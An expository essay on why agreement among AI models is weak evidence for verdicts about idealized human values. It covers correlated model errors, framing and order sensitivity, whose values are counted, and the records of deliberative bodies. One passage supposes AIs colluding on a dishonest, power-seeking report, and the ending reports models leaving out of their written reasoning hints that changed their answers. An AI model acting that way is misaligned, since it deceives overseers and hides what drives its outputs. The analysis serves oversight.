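Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

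Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one model was wrong, a second was also wrong 64% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors had been independent. On a dataset of preferences meant to make AI safer, which is closer to a question about values, the models matched the preferred answer 71% of the time on average, and a majority vote of the three matched it only 68% of the time.

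An AI's verdict is also a prediction, and AI forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Asking one model repeatedly is not much of a check either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

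Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people, which can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to one of their answer keys barely changed the measured correlation, but they acknowledge that systematic errors could distort it. Similarly, if several AIs agreed about values and nearly everyone alive disagreed with them, the AIs might share a flaw, or they might have correctly worked out what people would value after ideal reflection.

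### Why models resemble one another

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may happen because developers use the same sources of training data, or because text that one model wrote ends up in the training data of another.

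Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this study exaggerated the similarity. Two answers to the same question share many words even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs counted as similar by the study's main threshold. But the study's original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran the time question on 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used the river. Neither team measured how often people would choose it, so it is unclear how much of this similarity is specific to AI.

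Models trained on the same text can make the same factual errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about the features of 300 writing systems and found that they wrongly attributed or missed features in nearly the same pattern. It attributes this to the text that the whole field trains on, rather than to any one company's choices. In other tests, some of the overlap in errors comes from difficult questions, as it may have for the student programmers. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the leading models, the correlation between those models' errors fell from about 0.47 to 0.28.

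### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often run many models and look for predictions that the models share. Each model already has support from physics and from its own record, and Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered what would have to be true for agreement to add much to that support. If at least one model is likely to be right about a prediction, and all the models agree on it, the prediction is likely to be true. Agreement should also raise scientists' confidence if the models are much more likely to agree on a true prediction than on a false one.

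Parker concluded that scientists could not assume these conditions held for the models of the time, so agreement alone did not show that an interesting prediction about future climate was likely to be true. One reason for caution is that research centers borrow code from one another and build new models out of old ones. In 2011, David Masson and Reto Knutti arranged models in a kind of family tree, based on how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models from the same center were close together, as were models from different centers that shared a version of the same atmosphere code. Twenty models may therefore represent far fewer than twenty separate attempts at the problem.

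Even unrelated climate models can share an error, since they all have to approximate clouds. For example, many of them agree in producing a band of Pacific rain that observations contradict.

Dethier says philosophers generally seem to doubt that agreement between models shows they are right, but thinks scientists can use groups of models in more informative ways. For example, if models that treat clouds differently also predict different amounts of warming, scientists can use satellite records to find out which treatment is better. Designers comparing AI verdicts could study the AIs' assumptions in the same way, but they would have no observations of ideal reflection to test those assumptions against.

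### Common culture and common definitions

If three publishers in 1850 had each trained an AI on English books and asked it whether people would want women to vote after ideal reflection, all three AIs would probably have answered no, because most of the books assumed that women should not vote. Their agreement would have come from the books, so it would have been very poor evidence of what people would want after reflection.

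AIs are sometimes right to rely on the same culture. If the question is what the English people of 1850 would come to value, every competent AI should start from their culture. But it would be a mistake to assume that what those people already believed is what they would conclude after reflection, and three AIs that learned from the same books could easily all make it.

AIs will also agree if their designers give them all the same bad definition. Three honest and competent AIs given Yudkowsky's potted-plant procedure would decode the same waving leaves and report the same result. Suppose a bad definition would produce a wrong verdict, and people think there is a 40% chance that the definition is bad. If the AIs would agree whether the definition is good or bad, the chance that their verdict is correct stays at 60% or less, however many AIs there are.

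Separately built AIs might give the same dishonest report without ever communicating. For example, they could all report that people would want AIs in charge if each would gain power from that verdict. Their agreement would be more believable if the verdict required AIs to give up power.

### What disagreement shows

If two AIs give different answers to the same question under the same definition, they can't both be right. People can know this without an answer key or an understanding of how either AI works, and they can use it to calculate a minimum error rate. If two AIs give opposite answers to 30% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, and at least one AI is wrong on 15% or more of all the questions. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two AIs that always agree might always be wrong.

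This reasoning assumes that the definition has only one correct result. If the definition doesn't specify the order in which simulated people hear arguments, for example, two AIs could both follow it correctly and reach different verdicts. Their disagreement would still show the designers that they had left something out. Knight and Leveson's specification benefited in this way from an earlier three-version experiment, which had revealed unexpected ambiguities.

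Designers could also have separate teams write their own definitions. Agreement would then be evidence about the definitions as well as the AIs, but disagreement would be harder to interpret.

| | The AIs agree | The AIs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Same definition | Any error is one they share, such as a bad definition | At least one AI is wrong, or the definition is ambiguous |
| Separate definitions | The verdict may not depend on how the definitions differ | An AI may be wrong, or the definitions may lead to different values |

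The designers could write several definitions of ideal reflection and give each one to several AIs. But separate teams can still share assumptions. If every team assumed that calm judgments are better than passionate ones, agreement between their AIs would not test that assumption.

Engineers often design systems to stop when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how the system controlling the Airbus A310's wing flaps ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This works because a plane can land without the system and a train can wait. Similarly, people can go on making their own decisions when AIs disagree about ideal reflection, although the delay could do harm if one of the AIs was right.

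A majority vote may discard the best answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. That last figure overstates how much the dissenters knew, since with 15 models some will pick the right option by luck. But it is a good reason to look at a lone dissenter's argument before outvoting it, perhaps by having the dissenter debate a model in the majority.

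### Diversity that would make agreement count

Using AIs from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. On their main test, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of leading models from a single company (0.40). Retraining a small model from a different random starting point also added very little independence.

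Mixing leading models with smaller open models, which anyone can download, made the votes more independent. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right on 91.5% of questions, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An AI that makes unusual mistakes because it is bad at the task adds little to a comparison, so designers need accurate AIs that would go wrong for different reasons.

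When the question is about values, the AIs could learn from the writings of different cultures and use different methods. One might simulate people talking together for many years. Another might use records of how real people changed their minds after long study, and a third might examine the arguments and predict which would survive criticism. A flaw in the simulation would not affect the other two. Groups of people could provide another comparison, since Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as the AI panel.

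Agreement would also be stronger evidence if the AIs had opposite biases. Suppose one tends to wrongly conclude that people would keep farming animals, and another tends to wrongly conclude that they would stop. If both predict that people would stop, the first AI's bias can't explain its answer. That answer provides most of the evidence, because the first AI's mistakes usually go the other way.

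Designers would have to measure this independence on questions whose answers they can check. For agreement to raise the odds that a claim is right from even to 99 to 1, the AIs must be wrong together less than about 1% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, designers would need about 300 test questions with no shared mistakes. They could test the AIs' predictions of how 300 moral disagreements would change after a year of study. But the AIs might still share a mistake about longer reflection, such as assuming that people's values stop changing once they have heard all the arguments.

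## Does the answer depend on framing, order and whose values are used?

Suppose an AI says yes when designers ask whether people would give up farming animals after ideal reflection, and also says yes when they ask whether people would keep farming them. At least one answer must be wrong, just as when two AIs disagree, but this check needs only one AI. Designers can test any verdict similarly by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

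### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky named two ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer, spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because her wish depends on something random or too hard to calculate. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain indignantly if she didn't.

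Idealizing people can increase or reduce spread, the unpredictability of what they would want. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty affects many of her later decisions and makes them harder to predict. But someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. When there is too much chaos, his young AI may suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way instead of calling a programmer, but it must never guess. He thought it might be enough to act on if an AI were 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. He called his measures of spread and muddle ad hoc and gave no formula for either.

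### How much each choice matters

Designers could measure part of the spread with a first-order sensitivity index, which gives the share of a result's variation that comes from one factor alone.

Sensitivity index = variance of the average result across one factor ÷ total variance

Suppose someone asks an AI what share of people would support a policy after ideal reflection. They describe the policy in two ways and present the arguments in two orders.

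| | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Framing B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The four results lie 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 from the overall mean of 0.55, so the total variance is 0.0925. The two framing averages each lie 0.3 from the overall mean, so their variance is 0.09. Framing therefore accounts for 0.09 ÷ 0.0925, or about 97% of the variance. The order averages have a variance of 0.0025, so order accounts for about 3%.

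The index doesn't measure how large the variation is. If the four results were 0.90, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83, framing would still account for 97% of the variance, but a clear majority would support the policy every time. The index can also miss factors that matter only in combination. If support in the two orders were 0.9 and 0.1 under framing A, and 0.1 and 0.9 under framing B, every framing and every order would average 0.5, so both indices would be zero, although changing either factor would reverse the verdict. Designers should look at the individual results too.

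*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) separates the effects of language, wording and answer format on models' political scores from the randomness in each model's responses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over many wordings or repeated runs shrinks the variation they cause, but not the effect of a choice that stays fixed, such as the scoring method. Researchers should therefore report how the result changes with that choice.

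### Philosophers change their answers too

An AI's verdict is a prediction about people, so designers also need to know how much framing and order affect careful human judgment. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers as much as it influenced other academics. They then tried to eliminate the effect.

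For the second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read versions of the trolley problem with a runaway boxcar. In one case, someone could flip a switch to divert it, and in another, someone could push a hiker in front of it. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when participants read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The share who gave flipping and pushing the same rating was 24% when the switch case came first and 45% when it came second.

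Framing had an even larger effect. Participants imagined a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the options gave the number of people who would "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble. When equivalent options gave the number who would "be saved", 32% did. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

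The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others on the boxcar cases, but neither effect was detectably smaller among them.

A minute or two of thought is a weak test of ideal reflection. Order might also affect people's principles less than their judgments about cases. The doctrine of double effect treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it when they had read one case first, and 46% when they had read the other first. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

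Still, the results support the earlier worry that the order in which simulated people hear arguments could change what they conclude.

### Tests on language models

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports the tests mentioned earlier, in which language models but not people favored one answer to yes-or-no questions. The first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the second, which compared models with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no". Rewording a question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action was the same.

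A model's "no" could reflect its judgment, a bias toward the word itself, or where that option is listed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these using 1.35 million trials with ten leading models and twenty dilemmas. It scores each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a total bias of −0.91 on yes-or-no questions. Of this, −0.70 was a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull toward whichever option came last.

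GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model leaned by 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. It would have ranked among the best models on a test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose".

Models' judgments about personal conflicts are similarly unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

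| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The model explained before judging | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| The model gave free-form advice | 55.0% |

The other rows only make sense in comparison with the first. Changing a trivial detail had no more effect than running the same question again, while retelling the story in a different voice had about three times as much. Part of the last figure may come from the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into categories. When a model had at first blamed nobody, its verdict changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. Models built for longer reasoning still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

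Other irrelevant changes can also alter models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, though more capable models were less susceptible.

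Inconsistency is harder to see than variation, because each answer can look sensible by itself. To test for it, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as betraying one's group or defiling something sacred. A model that calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A has no consistent ranking. Of 60 sets of comparisons, only 36 fitted a single ranking even loosely. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases.

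Averaging hid the problem. When Wasson and colleagues combined all the answers, four of the five models had consistent and nearly identical rankings. But for three of those four, the combined ranking matched none of the sets of answers that went into it. The researchers read each answer before the model had done any reasoning, which may have made the models look worse. Even so, designers who average an AI's verdicts over many framings could report values that the AI gave under none of them.

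### Whose values the reflection starts from

The answer ought not to depend on framing or order, but it clearly should depend on whose values are used. Designers have to choose an extrapolation base, the set of people whose values the idealization starts from. Arbital recommends all living humans, which it calls an obvious Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. This base would include young children and isolated peoples who have never heard of AI. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, and it seems unfair to ignore them because they are powerless.

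Arbital gives three arguments against adding other mammals:

- Designers could be wrong that animals deserve a say, and including them would build in the mistake. If animals do deserve one, extrapolated humans can decide to give it to them.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer.
- People disagree about animals, so those who care can use their own share of influence to protect them. Arbital expects even a small minority to succeed if its members care strongly and most others have little to gain from hurting animals.

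The first two arguments would also justify including only the people who contributed to the AI. Contributors might be wrong to give everyone a say, other people might want terrible things, and the contributors' extrapolated selves could let everyone else in later. Arbital accepts this, so its case for including all living humans depends mainly on fairness and on avoiding a fight over who controls the AI. Living people can object if they are left out, but animals and the dead can't, even though some of the dead contributed ideas and their values would be less alien than an animal's. If the living think it fair to include the dead, the extrapolated selves of the living can do so.

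The ability to object is an awkward reason for giving someone a say, since infants, like animals, can't object. Arbital has to include infants for a separate reason, decency, and people who care about animals could appeal to decency too.

Christiano objected, in a comment on the Arbital page, that no choice of weights stands out clearly enough to settle the matter. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, and another equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI can extrapolate. A rich person might want weights based on present influence. Others might include everyone who has ever lived, or people who would have existed in future generations. Christiano added that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural default is to give each person enough influence that she has no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor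 and regulator, the people best able to obstruct the project.

His objection is convincing as a point about conflict, but it doesn't show that powerful people deserve more weight. A designer could accept some risk of conflict for the sake of equality. That would be a moral decision, and the designer couldn't defend it by calling it the obvious option.

The choice of how to weight people's values can change the answer. Suppose 80% of people in poorer countries and 30% of people in richer countries would support a policy after ideal reflection. If the poorer countries have 85% of the world's people but 40% of its wealth, support is 72.5% when every person counts equally and 50% when each group is weighted by its wealth. The figures differ because of the weighting, even if the AI calculated both correctly.

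The answer also depends on the rule for combining people's wishes. Bostrom proposed a bargaining model in which, if negotiations fail, each participant has a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the other 99%'s future would be good. For the 99%, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up almost everything to avoid the draw. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator.

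Designers should report the verdict separately for each reasonable base (the group whose values are used) and each rule for combining those values, because averaging the results would hide a moral choice. If the verdict changes with the base, designers need to defend the base they chose. They have an error to correct only if the AI misjudged the people in that base, which can happen even when the base includes everyone. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

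### Reading a stable or unstable verdict

No test of framing and order would reveal that error, because an AI that underestimates the same people's concerns in every version of the question can still give a stable verdict. Stability is therefore only modest evidence that a verdict is right. Suppose 90% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones would stay the same under every variation. A stable result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 50% probability that the verdict is right to 60%. An unstable result has a ratio of 1/4, which lowers it to 20%.

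A stable verdict means little if the test could not have changed it, so designers can first check that it could. Huang found that models' biases mostly showed up on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Gemini 3 Flash seemed unbiased partly because it was nearly undecided on only three of the dilemmas, and it may have had two large biases that pulled in opposite directions. Designers should therefore include questions on which the AI is nearly undecided. They could also give a copy of the AI a known bias, for example by training it to underestimate one region's values, and see whether the test's variations reveal it. If the biased copy passes, passing is weak evidence that an AI is unbiased. To detect biases of this kind, they could compare the AI's picture of people's present values with surveys of those people.

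An unstable verdict has more possible causes. Designers should first repeat the same question to see how much the answer varies by chance. If changing the framing shifts the answer more than that, they should then check whether the idealization procedure mentions what they changed.

If changing only the wording of a request changes the AI's answer, the AI must have made a computation or reporting error in at least one case, because the same people reflecting by the same procedure would reach the same result. Huang offers one remedy for errors that come from the answer format, which is to let models state their decisions in their own words and have a second model classify them. The resulting classifications agreed closely with the models' detailed ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

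If changing the order in which the simulated people hear the arguments changes the AI's answer, the AI may be wrong about the effect of order, or people may really reach different conclusions. Designers could check which is true over short periods by varying the order of the arguments in the year of study proposed earlier. Suppose the AI predicts a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. If the real gap is close to zero, the AI has made a computation error. If the real gap is also about 20 points, the AI is right, and the question has no single answer until someone chooses an order. Testing again after several years would show whether the gap closes, but if it were still closing slowly, the result would be inconclusive.

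An AI can sometimes still do something useful when there is no single answer. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences go in a circle. If her request varied widely depending on how the AI explained this, the AI could let her choose her own toppings and only make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous.

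Designers might also look for a procedure that gives a clearer answer, but if they can choose any order of arguments, they can probably find one that produces the verdict they want. Yudkowsky would allow only a very small search, varying how far to extrapolate and trying two orders for the steps of the calculation. The search must look only for agreement among people's wishes and accept the first adequate result, which a Last Judge would then check. If neither order works, he wanted the AI to stop, because "it looks like humankind doesn’t want anything."

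## What the records of real deliberative bodies let outsiders check

Varying the framing and order of a question only compares an AI's answers with one another. Courts, assemblies and committees leave a record of how actual people reached a decision, and many people think this makes real deliberation accountable in a way a computed verdict can't be. Outsiders can use a good record to check whether the participants followed their procedure, what reasons they gave, who objected and what they left out. The record can't prove they decided correctly, though epistemic proceduralists would say that even a mistaken decision may be binding.

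The records of the US Supreme Court, an Irish citizens' assembly and the committee that sets American interest rates differ greatly in how much outsiders can learn from them.

### Signed opinions and dissents

In 1892 Homer Plessy, a man of mixed ancestry, sat in a railway car that Louisiana law reserved for white passengers. A detective arrested him, as the campaigners behind this test case had planned. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld the law seven to one. The majority held that separating the races did not mark either as inferior, and that if Black people thought it did, they were choosing to read the law that way.

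Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in a signed dissent that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black people out of white cars, not the reverse. He called the Constitution "color-blind" and predicted that the decision would be as harmful as *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

Because both sides published their reasons, anyone could see that the decision depended on a claim about what enforced separation means. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the court unanimously rejected that claim for public schools, citing psychological research on the harm that segregation does to children. It also rejected any contrary language in *Plessy*.

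Nobody could have learned from the 1896 record alone that Harlan was right. People remember his dissent in *Plessy* because later judges agreed with his conclusion, but most dissents never become law. Harlan was also an unreliable guide. The same dissent describes the Chinese as a race too different from Americans to become citizens. Three years later he wrote the unanimous opinion that let a Georgia county keep funding a high school for white students after it had closed the one for Black students. His *Plessy* dissent was valuable because it gave later readers an argument they could assess for themselves.

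The published opinions also hide much disagreement. A study of the Supreme Court in the late 1800s by Epstein, Segal and Spaeth, cited by the economist Meade (2005) in *The FOMC*, found a dissent rate of 40% in the justices' private votes but only 9% in their published decisions. Even the unanimity of *Brown* was partly a decision about what to publish. Justice Stanley Reed had been ready to dissent until Chief Justice Earl Warren persuaded him to join the others. Readers in 1954 couldn't have known this from the opinion, and historians pieced it together from law clerks' recollections and private papers.

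### A thousand pages of evidence

An Irish citizens' assembly left a much fuller record of what its members heard. In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016 the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, asked 99 citizens to consider whether to change it. Their chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, described the process to a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017).

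A polling company recruited the members to match the adult population in age, gender, social class and region. Over five weekends they heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and representative groups, and six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, and the assembly published all of them. The experts' papers and other material filled nearly 1,000 pages.

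Outsiders could use this material to see what the assembly had left out. Laffoy said she regretted having to turn groups away, and listed her criteria for choosing among them. A rejected group could point to its published submission and show that nobody had put its argument to the members. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" and asked parliament to investigate how it had reached its recommendations, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*. Anyone assessing this complaint could count the speakers on each side and read what they had said.

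The members voted on four ballots, and the answers to the earlier ones determined which questions they reached later.

| Recommendation | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Do not keep the constitutional article in full | 87% |
| Replace or amend it | 56% |
| Replace it with a provision that lets parliament legislate on abortion | 57% |
| Make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

These figures are more informative than a summary that the assembly favored reform, because they show that nearly everyone wanted a change but a few members could have altered its form. The report also printed members' written comments word for word. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion* reported Laffoy's promise that the report would include "dissenting voices".

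Laffoy told parliament that the results followed "a thorough and rational thought process" by each member. Outsiders can't confirm this from the record, because members voted by secret ballot and the assembly did not broadcast their table discussions. They know what the members heard, but not why any particular member voted as she did.

Outsiders can more easily check whether organizers followed the rules. In early 2018, Laffoy announced that a recruiter had found seven replacement members of the assembly through personal contacts instead of the required method. The seven had joined after the abortion votes, so they could not have affected those results.

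The assembly could only make recommendations. A parliamentary committee reviewed its work and concluded in December 2017 that the article should be removed (Oireachtas, *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report*, 2017). Parliament then debated the committee's report and passed the bill that led to a referendum (Involve, *Citizens’ Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum*). In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change.

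The referendum gave everyone who disliked the assembly's conclusions a chance to defeat them, but it didn't test whether those conclusions were right. In 1983, 66.9% of voters had voted to put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution. The two lawful referendums had opposite results by almost the same margin, so one of the majorities was wrong unless the right answer changed in the 35 years between them.

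### How publicity changes a discussion

Publishing more of a deliberation can make it worse. In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster compared two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The delegates in Philadelphia in 1787 met in secret, while the French assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of noisy public galleries. Elster argued that an audience encourages speakers to posture and makes changing their minds embarrassing. James Madison, one of the Philadelphia delegates, thought secrecy had let them give up positions when they heard better arguments.

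Elster also saw a drawback to secrecy. Speakers in public have to present their demands as good for everyone, and this pretense can restrain them. In private they can trade favors. The delegates in Philadelphia, meeting behind closed doors, agreed to protect the slave trade until 1808, a bargain whose main victims had no representatives there. Madison's notes of the debates did not appear until 1840.

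The two assemblies differed in many ways besides secrecy, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The US Federal Reserve, or Fed, accidentally provided a better test. Staff had taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later agreed to publish future ones, with a five-year delay. Researchers could then compare what members said when they thought the transcripts didn't exist with what they said when they knew the public would read them.

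Greenspan had warned that publishing the Fed's discussions would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this by recording whether each member spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposals between 1989 and 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, but their official votes showed no such change. The Fed had published votes all along, so this supports Meade and Stasavage's view that publishing the discussions caused the drop in spoken disagreement.

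Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, measured more of what changed. They followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 and separately analyzed the part of each meeting where members give prepared views on the economy and the later part where they respond to the chairman's proposal.

| Average change per member after 1993 | Views on the economy | Debate on policy |
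|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% |

Members seem to have prepared more and talked to one another less. The newest members changed most, since they had the most to gain or lose from how outsiders judged them. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience, they quoted more figures, asked fewer questions about policy and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan. Yet the topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed next. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt, but they add that this doesn't show the Fed made better decisions.

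Some of the apparent loss may come from changes in the transcripts. Staff began editing them lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections. This is less likely to distort the comparison between newer and older members, since staff edited everyone's remarks.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, are more optimistic. They counted sentences containing words typical of reasoning in every transcript from 1978 to 2007. The share rose from 14.3% before the Fed began publishing transcripts to 18.6% afterward, but the increase began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After they adjusted for leadership and other factors, publication had no significant effect. Their measure may miss part of what Greenspan feared losing, because it also counts reasoning in prepared speeches that don't respond to what anyone else said.

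Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes in the research. Meade originally reported that voting members disagreed with Greenspan in 28% of their statements about interest rates. Two other economists alerted her to an error, and the corrected figure was 11.8%. That is still higher than the 7.5% rate of official dissent, so even a complete record of votes doesn't reveal all the disagreement.

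Members may also move their arguments to places where nobody keeps a record. A former governor recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that officials settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 208 of the 449 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 onward. But private visits can't explain everything that changed after 1993, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, whom Greenspan was less likely to visit.

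A list of votes can also mislead outsiders about who decides, because a vote of twelve people may be close to one person's judgment. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect.

The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next. As a compromise, the bank publishes a transcript of only the second day, after eight years, so outsiders get each member's considered reasons but can't see how the members arrived at them. Kevin Warsh, whose review led to these rules, has chaired the Fed since May 2026. According to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), he is reducing the number of votes on interest rates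 and disclosing less than earlier chairs did. Even a body that really deliberates may leave a poor record, because the people in charge can decide to keep less of one.

### Stated reasons and real ones

A complete record of someone's reasons may still omit what caused her decision. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 American federal magistrate judges how much money they would award a severely injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The man's injuries made the request plainly hopeless, yet the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. A judge explaining her award would be unlikely to mention a request she had just rejected, so her written reasons could be sincere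 and still omit something that had lowered the award by nearly a third.

Researchers test AI models in much the same way. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

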